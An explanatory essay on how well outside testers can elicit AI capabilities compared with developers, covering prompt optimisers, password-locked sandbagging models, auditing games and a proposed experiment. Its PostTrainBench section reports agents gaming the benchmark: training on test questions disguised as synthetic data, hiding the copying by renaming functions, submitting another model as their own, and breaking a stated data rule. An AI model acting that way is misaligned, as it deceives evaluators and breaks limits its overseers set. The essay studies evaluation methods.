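"GEPA: Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning" compares GEPA with plain prompts and other optimisers, not with human experts. The gains show that a program can do better than a plain prompt, but they are only weak evidence that it can replace a skilled tester.

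### Twenty hours of expert work

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff et al., 2024) describes an older case that does include an expert. Schulhoff, who had written a widely used guide to prompting, worked on a difficult labelling task in which the model had to read posts from an online forum for people with suicidal thoughts and decide whether the writer felt trapped with no way out. Two trained people had already labelled 221 posts. Schulhoff worked with 121 of them, and the other 100 were for the final test.

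He spent about 20 hours on it, in 47 recorded steps. The first prompt scored zero because the model's replies had the wrong format. His best prompt reached an F1 of 0.53 on the posts he was working with. It found 86% of the posts that expressed entrapment, but only 38% of the posts it flagged expressed entrapment.

The team then ran DSPy, a software framework that optimises prompts automatically. Over 16 rounds, it tried different sets of labelled examples, some with model-generated reasoning, and kept the set with the highest F1. Its best prompt scored 0.548 on the test posts. This isn't directly comparable with Schulhoff's 0.53, because that score comes from posts he had been using to improve his prompt. Schulhoff and colleagues report that the optimiser's prompt did much better than his on the test posts.

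This comparison has several weaknesses as evidence for the argument. Schulhoff had switched to GPT-4-32K early on because the previous model kept giving mental health advice instead of labels. The optimiser used a different version of GPT-4, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to elicitation alone. Someone also slightly edited one of the optimiser's two prompts by hand, and the team concludes that automation combined with human revision worked best.

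The test was also small. The optimiser's figures are consistent with 20 correct flags, 32 false alarms and one missed post, so its F1 score has a standard error of about 0.07. Flagging every post would have given an F1 score of 0.35.

Some of what Schulhoff did was wrong or accidental. He told the model to count only explicit statements of feeling trapped, although clinical experts found that people often express it indirectly. He also pasted a background email into the prompt twice by mistake. F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.45 when he removed the duplicate, and it also fell to 0.45 when he replaced the names in the email with random ones. Nobody could explain either drop. If he had never tried removing the duplicate, the second copy would have been a good example of what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge.

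A search program is well suited to finding effects like these because it only has to try a change and check the score, without any explanation of why the change works. The optimiser matched or beat Schulhoff without the email or the mistaken instruction, so whatever unwritten skill he used wasn't needed to reach that level on this task. This comparison involved only one expert, who worked with models from 2024 and was new to the subject of the posts.

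### Setting up the program

People still have to set up an automated elicitor, and that may take skill too. A case study from June 2026 measured how much the set-up matters. The elicitor was Claude Opus 4.6, which had to write a prompt that would get a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to produce poems matching a hidden judge's preferences. Opus could learn those preferences only from a limited number of scores.

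The researchers told Opus that near-perfect scores were possible and gave it general advice about testing different ideas. They also changed the harness so that whenever Opus submitted an answer, a fresh copy took over with a summary and all the earlier results. Together, these changes roughly doubled performance at every budget tested. The researchers conclude that default set-ups fail to elicit much of what agents can do.

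When GPT-5.5 had a budget of 1,000 scores, just telling it that high scores were possible raised its result from 0.13 to 0.41 on the researchers' scale. This is much like telling an outside team that the developer got 60%, or like the Glasgow physicists' trust in the Russian sapphire results. The researchers could tell the model this because they knew the task was learnable. Someone testing an unreleased model for a dangerous ability wouldn't know whether a high score was possible.

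Other plausible changes helped little. When the harness repeatedly prompted Opus to work harder, Opus wrote in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, although on average more than half the budget was left. When the harness prevented runs from ending until Opus had used 95% of its budget, Opus used up the remainder on large, repetitive batches. A long instruction to try hard didn't help either.

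Each successful change can be described in a sentence or two, so it is now easy to pass on. The researchers may have needed experience to think of these changes, but they also tried several that failed, and a patient novice could have done the same. They tested only one kind of task and present the results as proof that such gains are possible. For the argument from automation, the study is mainly a reason for caution about failures. If a program does worse than an expert, a better set-up might have doubled its score, so the failure is weak evidence that the expert's skill is tacit.

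### Agents that train other models

Post-training is harder to automate than writing a prompt, and outsiders usually can't do it on a developer's leading model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do it on small open models. Each agent received a base model, which has had only its general first training, and had to raise the model's score on one benchmark. The agent had ten hours, one H100 (a powerful AI chip) and internet access, but no starter code, data or human help. The test covered all 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks.

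The comparison point was the version of each model that its developer had post-trained and released. The scores are weighted averages across all combinations.

| Version of the model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 7.5 |
| Base model, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Released by the developer | 51.1 |

The best agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the released ones, but worked examples closed 24% of it without any training. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and use the right answer format, and think further progress will take more advanced methods.

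Unequal effort, rather than the tacit skill of the developers' staff, could explain much of the remaining 28-point difference, because official post-training takes thousands of hours of chip time. But the comparison also favours the agents in one respect, because each agent trained for a single benchmark while the developers were making models for general use.

This helps explain why agents sometimes beat the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, where Google's own version scored 67%. But this win is doubtful, because Rank and colleagues caught the same agent training on BFCL's test questions with three of the four base models. The 89% run presumably passed the check, since a flagged run gets the base model's score, but the AI judge that did the checking can miss such cases.

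Other agents broke the rules more deliberately. The judge raised 23 flags for training on test material across five agents, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Opus put test questions into its training data as "synthetic" examples, and once renamed functions in a way that made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the developer's released model as its own. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate data with OpenAI's models, then did so about four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts.

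An agent that trains on the answers has not matched anyone's skill, so an undetected case would make automation look better than it is. The detected cases probably didn't inflate the main result, since a flagged run gets no credit for training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no flagged runs, still scored 21.6%.

As with the poems, a poor set-up could hide an agent's abilities. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex harness but 7.7% in the open-source harness OpenCode, where it had only one run per combination. Anyone who tried only OpenCode would have concluded that the agent couldn't do post-training at all.

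Scores have since risen. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists an official score of 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a revised version of the benchmark. In the paper's own tests, which provided a written workflow and ready-made data, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 36.4%, about two-thirds of the way from the base models' score to that of the released models. In ten of its runs, DeepSeek's agent used a larger model as a teacher. Human experts have usually post-trained such larger models, so some of the experts' work may have reached the small models this way.

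### Skill that is copied without being written down

An agent may do well because its training included the habits of people who train and test models. Its success would then show that a machine can copy the skill, but not that anyone can put it into words. An apprentice can likewise learn a skill by watching, even if no one can explain it.

Gao and colleagues gave a model something like an apprenticeship. They recorded stronger models post-training small ones, kept 324 sessions that had gone well, and fine-tuned a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on those recordings. Its score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, even though it had the same written workflow before and after. The model therefore learned something from the recordings that it hadn't gotten from the workflow. A similar gain in a human newcomer would look like a large contact share.

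The missing part was not necessarily tacit. Before fine-tuning, the model completed a training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations, so it was not good at following the workflow. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the same workflow and did better without the recordings.

The stronger models made the recordings with extra written instructions to examine failures, check certain settings and submit the finished model properly. Gao and colleagues left these instructions out when they tested the smaller model. They don't report how well it does with the instructions but no fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the 17-point gain the instructions alone could have produced.

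The guidance did change what the stronger models did. Gao and colleagues compared 100 sessions with it and 100 without.

| Fault | Sessions without guidance | Sessions with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training data | 22 | 3 |
| No final model submitted | 4 | 0 |
| Trained model doesn't stop writing when it should | 23 | 14 |
| Mostly artificial training data | 22 | 18 |

Written advice nearly eliminated the use of too little data but had less effect on the other common faults. Avoiding those may take judgement, or the advice about them may have been less clear. The habits the fine-tuned model learned were not all tacit, since Gao and colleagues can describe many of them, such as updating all of a model's parameters, setting the marker that ends an answer, and choosing data that suits the test. The fine-tuned model copied its habits from other AI models, so the experiment doesn't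 trace the skill back to any human expert.

GEPA raises the same problem, because the model that rewrites the prompts may have learned the habits of people who write them well. But a small open model wrote prompts that helped GPT-4.1 Mini, so this ability can't be confined to a few experts at leading companies. The finished prompt is also plain text that other people can use, even if nobody can fully describe how to write it. DSPy's success on the forum posts depends less on judgement learned from people, since the program mostly tried random sets of examples and kept the best set.

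A skill that is copied along with a model may be as useful to outside testers as one that is written down, because anyone who can run the model can use the skill. Developers would still have an advantage if they could use their strongest models for elicitation months before anyone else. That advantage would come from unequal access, which a regulator can address without hiring the developer's former staff.

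### When there is no score to follow

All these programs need a numerical score to measure whether they are improving. Hacking challenges supply one, because the agent either finds the hidden text or doesn't. It is much harder to score whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon, since testers can't let anyone build the weapon. They have to use substitute tasks or ask experts to judge the answers.

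Expert judgement is too slow for most automatic searches. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per benchmark. If an expert needed an hour to mark each run, marking the smallest search would take 46 weeks of full-time work. A second model could do the marking, but the search would favour whatever that model rates highly, including answers that are convincing but wrong.

GEPA can also use written comments from human graders. This may improve the prompts, but it weakens the argument from automation, because the expert's judgement then reaches the program through the comments. Choosing the score also takes judgement, because optimising for a badly chosen score doesn't correct it. F1 gives equal weight to false alarms and missed cases, but Schulhoff and colleagues point out that missing someone at risk of suicide may be worse than a false alarm.

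A search also needs some attempts to score higher than others. Gao and colleagues' recording tasks included many difficult mathematics problems, but sessions on these rarely produced a measurable improvement, so the team filtered them out. The fine-tuned model was later relatively weak at training other models for competition mathematics. A person reading the transcripts might have spotted close attempts that the scores didn't reveal. In a safety test, a model that lacks one essential tool could score zero on every attempt, and a program that only rewrites prompts would never supply the tool.

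## Models with a known hidden ability as a yardstick for testers

An elicitation gap is the difference between two teams' results, and both may be far below the model's best. Suppose a developer's staff score 60% and an outside team scores 50%. If the model could reach 62%, the staff have almost found its limit, but if it could reach 95%, both teams have missed a great deal and the 10 points between them matter much less for safety. We can't tell from the two scores which is true.

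A developer can easily fail to elicit its model's full ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a third party can exceed the developer's result with a better harness, more computing power or "different intuitions about the model's strengths". More testing can't establish the limit of a model's ability, because the model may have failed only because nobody asked in the right way.

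*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) suggests looking for the upper limit of a model's ability on a small number of tasks, so that people can step in when something irrelevant, such as a website's bot test, stops the model. This should get testers closer to the limit, but they still won't know how far off they are.

### A model whose real score somebody knows

Researchers have got round this problem by making models whose hidden ability is known. They train a model to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password, and they measure its score with the password. Testers then try to raise the model's score without the password. If the model scores 70% with the password and 10% without, a team that reaches 40% has recovered half of the hidden 60 points. METR has suggested checking elicitation procedures on models like this.

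*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method because researchers knew of only a few natural cases to study. The paper also distinguishes eliciting an ability from supplying one. A tester may ask a model to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt, because that would supply the ability the test is meant to measure.

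Such a model could also put the developer's staff and outsiders on a more equal footing. If a third party makes it, neither team has worked with it before or knows any secrets about it. But the staff's advantage may consist of a feel for their own company's models, which this test would not measure.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports enough figures to show how the yardstick works. The models had to find security flaws in short pieces of code. The table gives success rates on 51 hard test items for a password-locked model and for the model it was made from.

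| Method | Password-locked model (%) | Unmodified model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.7 | 71.2 |
| One worked example | 13.7 | 81.0 |
| Ten turns of prompting by a weaker model | 39.2 | 76.5 |
| Brief training on a weaker model's answers | 61.4 | 23.5 |

Imagine that one team stops after the worked example and another holds the ten-turn conversation. The elicitation gap between them is 25.5 points, and without a yardstick the second team would look highly skilled. But it is still 32 points below the 71.2% that the unmodified model reaches with a plain prompt. It has recovered 55% of the hidden ability, against 18% for the first team and 86% for a team that trains the model. (With 51 items and one conversation for each, the 39.2% has a standard error of about 7 points.)

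The last row shows why testers can't just train every model as a precaution. The training that unlocked the password-locked model lowered the unmodified model's score from 71% to 24%, presumably because that model learned to imitate the weaker model's mistakes. Testers who don't know which kind of model they have would need to try several methods and keep the best result.

To distinguish between teams, the test model must also be hard enough that some teams fail to elicit its hidden ability and easy enough that others succeed. Finke and colleagues warn that if a few turns of prompting are enough to elicit the ability, success is weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere. But their own most resistant model scored 0% with every prompting method they tried and at most 7.8% after the standard amounts of training, so a novice and an expert would probably have got about the same result.

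### Where prompting works and where it doesn't

The best-known comparison of elicitation methods is *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). It used ordinary password-locked models and "circuit-broken" models, which hide their ability more robustly. Mahran (2026) summarises the main result in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Prompting brought out the real ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning brought it out of the circuit-broken model.

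*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* retested models from that study on multiple-choice questions. For each kind of hiding, it tested a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. Light fine-tuning here means LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

| Model | Five worked examples (%) | Prefill (%) | Light fine-tuning (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
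|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8 | 57.0 | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Password-locked, instruction-trained | 51.4 | 50.3 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8 | 60.8 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-trained | 28.1 | 25.4 | 34.0 | 29.4 |

On both password-locked models, prompting did much better than fine-tuning. The circuit-broken base model scored 27% when given five worked examples, about what guessing would give on questions with four options, but 61% when the tester wrote the opening of its answer. A team that tried only the worked examples would have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject, though writing the opening of the answer is just as easy to explain and needs no training access.

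Fine-tuning results also varied widely between trials. On the password-locked base model, light fine-tuning averaged 39% over five trials, with a spread of about 12 points, and full fine-tuning averaged 28%, with a spread of 17. Two equally skilled teams that each trained the model once could easily report very different scores.

Greenblatt and colleagues found fine-tuning much more effective, but how many examples it needed depended on the task. When the model had to write a long answer, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. The quality of the examples also mattered, since training on a weaker model's answers often left the score far below what the model achieved with the password, however many answers they used.

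An outside team may therefore fail on a task like the code-writing one because it lacks permission to fine-tune or good training examples, rather than skill. More practice with the prompting methods that Hofstätter and colleagues tried would not have unlocked the circuit-broken model. This explanation is much weaker for failures on multiple-choice questions, since prompting usually worked there and anyone can do it.

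### One team with and without training access

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit FAR.AI, came closer to testing people. One group prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second group of three or four people had to identify those two. The testers had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, then another 80 with it, and heard nothing about their results in between.

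They judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin flips would have got two or three right on average. But they did correct their verdict on one model, Cedar. After the first phase, they put the chance that Cedar was hiding something at 25% and described it as the only model fit for release. After training it on single worked examples and watching its scores jump, they raised the chance to 96%.

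The same people worked in both phases, so a lack of skill can't explain why they missed Cedar the first time and caught it the second. Access is the likelier explanation, though they also had 80 more hours. Lack of time did determine the verdict on Oak, the other model with a hidden ability. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and the team ran out of time before training any model on those. Later analysis found that one worked example would have raised Oak's score by about 36 points. A critic could reply that choosing what to try first when time is limited is the skill in question.

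The team's reading of transcripts counts more strongly against the idea that experts have a reliable feel for models. One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of a small model the team already had for comparison, padded to look larger. The team found its behaviour suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed, and put the chance that it was hiding something at 95%. They had expected a larger model to do better, and this affected how they read the transcripts. This was only one team, so a more experienced one might have done better.

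The game also showed that the score with the password is an imperfect yardstick, because a model can definitely reach it but can also exceed it. The password raised Oak's score by 13 points and training raised it by 36, so a team that trained Oak would have recovered 277% of its hidden ability. Some of the extra gain comes from teaching. On noughts and crosses, training on one winning game took most of the models close to 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. Judging teams by their best score would reward this, so a comparison would need a rule for how much teaching counts as elicitation.

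### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's blind auditing exercise of 2025 is the clearest precedent for giving several teams the same model. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, without telling them how the model had been trained. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. Those three could examine the model's internal parameters and its training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model messages and read its replies.

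This fits the access explanation, but with only four teams it is weak evidence. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the team with the least access a quarter of the time. The teams were also trying to identify the model's objective rather than measure its abilities. Each team either found the objective or didn't, so there was no score from which to calculate a shortfall.

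Sheshadri and colleagues point out that people can't repeat a game like this once they know the answer. A study that tested the same people before and after they worked with experts would need a new model for each test, and the models would have to be equally hard to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using AI agents, which start each run with no memory of the last. Their agents investigated 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation.

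The results show that access isn't always enough. With an ordinary chat interface, the agents identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Three further prompting techniques left this rate almost unchanged, at 34.5% to 35.0%. When software used the same techniques to try a wide range of prompts, the rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internals did worse than the software, and one of them lowered the rate to 22.3%. So the agents had useful techniques but used them badly. Using a program to apply the techniques helped, and an outside team could copy that program.

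No published study seems to have given models with hidden abilities to several teams of differing experience. Taylor and colleagues gave such models to only one team. Marks and colleagues used four teams, but their model had no hidden ability to measure. A study combining the two designs would take fairly little work, since Taylor and colleagues and Finke and colleagues have released their models, but no one who has read the papers could take part.

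### Whether artificial hiding resembles an ordinary failure

A hidden-ability model is a good test of elicitation skill only if unlocking it resembles testers' normal work, which it sometimes does. Greenblatt and colleagues mention an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Like a password-locked model, those models had an ability that appeared or disappeared with an irrelevant detail of the prompt. Oak's "password" was a small detail of how the harness laid out its list of tools. Testers meet accidental faults like these all the time, and a careful tester might find them by varying the format.

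But a password-locked model follows a simple rule, while an ordinary model may underperform for many reasons that depend on the context. Its hidden ability may also be unusually easy to recover, because researchers often train the model on the task before hiding the ability. In a small experiment, models that learned to hide an ability from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it later. Teams could therefore appear more skilled on these models than they would on models that underperform naturally. Taylor and colleagues suggest that their own models fall between a model that testers have merely failed to elicit and one that is scheming against them.

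Locked models also differ from ordinary ones in that they imitate a weaker model. By Mahran's theoretical argument, if the imitation were perfect, no test of behaviour could tell the two apart, and every team that only prompted the locked model would get the weaker model's score. Prompting works on locked models because the imitation is imperfect. A team that does well may therefore be good at finding flaws in the imitation, which isn't part of testing an ordinary model.

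The most important difference for this question is that many of the largest gains from elicitation come from the harness. Greenblatt and colleagues say their models are meant to test whether a method finds abilities that a prompt could reach, and may not indicate what tools or further training could add. On ARC-AGI-3, the problem was the Standard harness, which discarded GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, rather than anything hidden in the model. A tester could be excellent at unlocking password-locked models and still never notice a fault like that.

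Researchers could instead hide the ability with a fault in the software. They would record the model's score in a harness that works well, break one part, and give the broken version to testers with permission to change anything. ARC Prize's two harnesses happen to form such a pair, but testers who follow the field already know how to fix that fault, so a fair test would need unpublished faults.

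## An experiment that separates tacit skill from access, secrecy and effort

When an outside team falls short of a developer's score, it usually has less access to the model, has less time and can't see the developer's methods. Any of these could explain the difference. An experiment could give everyone the same access and time and change only how the outsiders learn those methods, but nobody seems to have run one.

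### Four arms

The experiment would use one model, one set of new tasks and four groups of teams, or "arms".

| Arm | Who takes part | How they prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer's staff | Practise as they normally would |
| Unaided | Outside teams | Practise by themselves |
| Protocol | Outside teams | Practise with the developer's written protocol |
| Joint work | Outside teams | Practise with the protocol and beside the developer's staff |

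It would run as follows:

1. An independent organiser, such as a government institute, obtains a frozen version of the model for every team to use.
2. The organiser assigns the outside teams to the three outside arms at random.
3. All teams prepare for 10 working days on practice tasks.
4. The organiser reveals a new kind of task that none of the teams or the protocol's writers have seen. Each team gets 50 examples and 20 working days to build its harness, write its prompts and fine-tune the model if it wants to.
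5. Each team hands in its finished set-up. The organiser runs it once on 200 more tasks of the same kind, with the same limit on tokens for everyone.

All arms get the same amount of preparation time, because people who work beside an expert for two weeks also get practice during that time. Joint work ends before the new tasks appear, so the developer's staff can pass on their methods but can't build the outsiders' harness for these tasks.

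Giving every team the same hours and computing power rules out unequal effort as an explanation for different results, but it also leaves part of the skill unmeasured, since good testers know when a model is worth more of their time. The organiser could let teams stop early and record when they do.

Reviewers who don't know which arm a team belongs to would then read transcripts of the final runs. They would look for cheating and scoring errors, and judge whether each failure had an easy fix. A harness can reveal who built it, so the organiser should ask reviewers to guess each team's arm. If they guess right much more than a quarter of the time, the blinding has failed.

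With 12 teams per arm, the experiment would produce 9,600 transcripts, far too many to read. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in 2026 had a similar problem. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Reviewing a random sample of 20 transcripts per team would be manageable, taking 960 hours if two people each spent half an hour on every transcript.

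The organiser can randomly assign outsiders to the three outside arms, so differences between those arms would show the effects of the protocol and of joint work. The organiser can't randomise who has worked at a developer, so the gap between the developer and unaided arms could also reflect whom the developer hires.

### Defining equal access

Outside testers have long had trouble separating access from skill. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes what the testers wrote after an early outside test of GPT-4, which was that a reliable judgement would require the final version of the model and their own fine-tuning. They had neither, so their result couldn't show how good they were at elicitation.

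Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts:

- Model access. Black-box access lets testers send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability of each output token, and fine-tuning on the testers' own data. White-box access opens the internals fully.
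- Model information, which covers training data, the deployed system's settings, the developer's internal tests and its safety measures.
- Time.

Each of the three access levels combines a type of model access with an amount of information. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information.

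The organiser should go through the taxonomy item by item rather than simply put every team on the same level, because the higher levels supply know-how as well as permissions. For example, comprehensive information includes the design of the developer's own harness, which would already give the unaided arm much of the protocol.

| What the developer provides | Unaided arm | Protocol and joint-work arms |
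|---|---|---|
| A version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests | Yes | Yes |
| The model's raw reasoning, token probabilities and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt, tools and sampling settings | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the developer's harness | No | Yes |
| Techniques and transcripts from internal tests | No | Yes |

The experiment could also equalize access by restricting the developer's staff to the same grey-box interface as everyone else, so the developer wouldn't have to show outsiders the model's full internals. The staff might then score lower than they would in their normal work, but the comparison would be fairer.

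The 20 working days in step 4 match the minimum appropriate for most model evaluations under the European Union's code of practice. Testers often get less. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR (2026) had 10 working days with Claude Opus 5.5. In a week or two, testers mostly have to rely on existing tools, so a short experiment would give skilled teams little chance to do better than others.

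### Reading an invented result

Suppose, using invented figures, that the unaided teams average 40%, the protocol teams 52%, the joint-work teams 58% and the developer's teams 60%. The elicitation gap is 20 points. The protocol closes 12 of them, so the codified share is 60%. Joint work closes another 6, so the contact share is 30%. The last 2 points, or 10%, are unexplained and could come from the developer's hiring, from skill that takes longer than two weeks to pick up, or from chance.

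The contact share of 30% may not all be tacit skill, because the developer's staff may reveal secrets in conversation that they left out of the protocol. For example, an engineer might mention that the model does better when tool results come in a certain format.

To find out how much of the benefit came from this kind of information, the organiser could record the joint sessions, including the screens. Someone who had attended none of the sessions would then put everything useful from the recordings into a second protocol. New outside teams would get both protocols but never meet the developer's staff.

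If the new teams scored 57%, the second written protocol would have produced 5 of the 6 points that seemed to need contact. The codified share would rise to 85%, and only 5% of the gap would still depend on contact. If they scored 52%, the second protocol would have added nothing, and the case for tacit skill would be stronger.

In that case, another group could watch the recordings themselves. A viewer can see which line of a transcript made the expert stop scrolling, even if the expert never said why. If watching helps where reading didn't, the skill is hard to put into writing but can still be passed on to people who have never met an expert. Collins calls this kind of knowledge ostensive. A regulator could then require recordings as well as documents.

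Recording may also change what people say, because staff will probably reveal fewer secrets if they know their employer could replay the session. The organiser could leave a random half of the sessions unrecorded and compare the scores, though with a dozen teams only a large difference would be detectable.

### How many teams

The number of teams matters more than the number of tasks. Suppose the organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two arms. The calculation has three steps.

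1. On 200 pass-or-fail tasks with a score near 50%, the sampling error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points.
2. Teams also differ in ability. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the variance of a team's measured score is 8² + 3.5², or about 76.5.
3. The number of teams per arm is n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 76.5 / 10², which is about 12. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection.

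The experiment needs 48 teams, 12 in each of four arms. Adding tasks would barely reduce that number, because each arm would still need 10 teams even if an unlimited supply of tasks removed the error from sampling them.

The standard deviation of 8 points is an assumption. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Llama model on SQuAD2.0, their scores had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, but testers have more choices to make on agent tasks. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says broader evaluations have more sources of variance. If the standard deviation were 12 points, each arm would need about 25 teams.

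Most published pairs of scores come from one developer team and one outside team, and comparing them gives much weaker evidence than it seems to. In a test that considers only the 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 5 points, so a 10-point gap would count as significant. But if teams vary by 8 points, two teams from the same pool would differ by 10 points or more about 42% of the time.

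In the invented result, the differences between arms are of very different sizes, and so are the numbers of teams needed to detect them.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Teams per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and unaided | 20 | 3 |
| Protocol and unaided | 12 | 8 |
| Joint work and protocol | 6 | 33 |
| Developer and joint work | 2 | 300 |

(The formula is slightly optimistic for small arms, so it would be safer to add a team or two to those.)

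The comparison between joint work and protocol bears most directly on tacit skill, and it needs 33 teams per arm. With 12 teams per arm, the 95% interval for the contact share of 30% would run from about −7% to 67%. An experiment of that size could show that the protocol works but would provide little information about what contact adds.

There are not 33 expert outside teams, let alone 99 for three arms. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of small groups. The organiser could stretch their numbers in several ways:

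- Count pairs of people as teams, so that an organisation with 20 testers supplies 10. Colleagues share habits, so the organiser should spread each organisation's pairs evenly over the arms.
- Test every outside team before the preparation starts. If the early scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones, adjusting for them multiplies the number of teams needed by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The 33 teams become 17.
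- Repeat a smaller experiment with each new model and pool the results. Three rounds with 12 new teams per arm would give 36, and would also show whether the answer changes from model to model.

Recruiting skilled programmers who have never tested a model would also provide more participants, but the result would apply to newcomers rather than to organisations like METR.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

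The organiser would have to make many choices after the scores come in, such as whether to drop a faulty task or how to treat a team that quits. Suppose the protocol has no effect, and the organiser can pick from five analyses, each with a 5% chance of showing a false effect. If the analyses were independent, at least one would show an effect 23% of the time. Real analyses overlap, so the figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

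Preregistration limits this freedom by having researchers publish their plan before they collect data. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues offer a step-by-step version for AI evaluations. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, write a project plan and register it. They can change the plan later, but they must record and justify each change so readers can see which ones came after the results were known.

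For this experiment, the registered plan should settle at least the following:

- The main comparison is between the joint-work and protocol arms.
- Somebody who can't see the scores decides which tasks are faulty.
- A run in which the model cheats counts as a failure in every arm.
- A team that quits keeps its place in the analysis, with the last set-up it handed in.
- The developer can't edit the protocol once the new tasks have appeared.

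PREP-Eval focuses on evaluating AI systems, but this experiment studies the testers. The plan would therefore also need some rules from clinical trials, such as how the organiser assigns teams to arms and keeps reviewers from learning which arm each team is in. Carro and colleagues expect that documenting changes and lessons in a standard form will help evaluators learn from one another, so the record from each experiment could improve the next protocol.

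### Testers who change employers

Until someone runs the experiment, natural experiments may provide weaker versions of it. Testers sometimes leave a developer for an outside body and take what they have learned with them. If the outside body's scores then catch up with that developer's, the tester's arrival may be the reason.

A fair comparison needs similar bodies that hired nobody. Suppose the body that made the hire goes from 10 points behind the developer to 4 behind, while the others go from 10 behind to 8. The others' improvement shows what better tools and documents would have achieved anyway, so the hire accounts for about 4 points, not 6. (These figures are invented too.)

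Those 4 points could still come from secrets rather than skill, which tests on other companies' models would help settle. If the body also gets better results from models made by companies where its new colleague never worked, the colleague probably brought a general skill, or at least methods that work everywhere. If it improves only on the former employer's models, the colleague more likely brought knowledge of that employer's training and tools. Secrets about one model should also become less useful as newer models replace it.

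No published study seems to have tracked testers' scores before and after such a move. Hiring also tends to coincide with other changes, since an organization that can afford to hire an engineer from a developer may be buying more computing power at the same time.

Tests by rival developers could also help separate general skill from inside knowledge. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that in August 2025 the two companies published results from safety tests each had run on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of their safeguards for the tests, so each had better access than a customer would. But the tests mainly covered bad behaviour, such as flattery and helping with misuse. To measure elicitation skill, the companies would have to run the same capability tasks on their own and each other's models, and let an outside team do the same.

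### Evaluators inside the companies

A larger natural experiment began in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive such access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in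 public.

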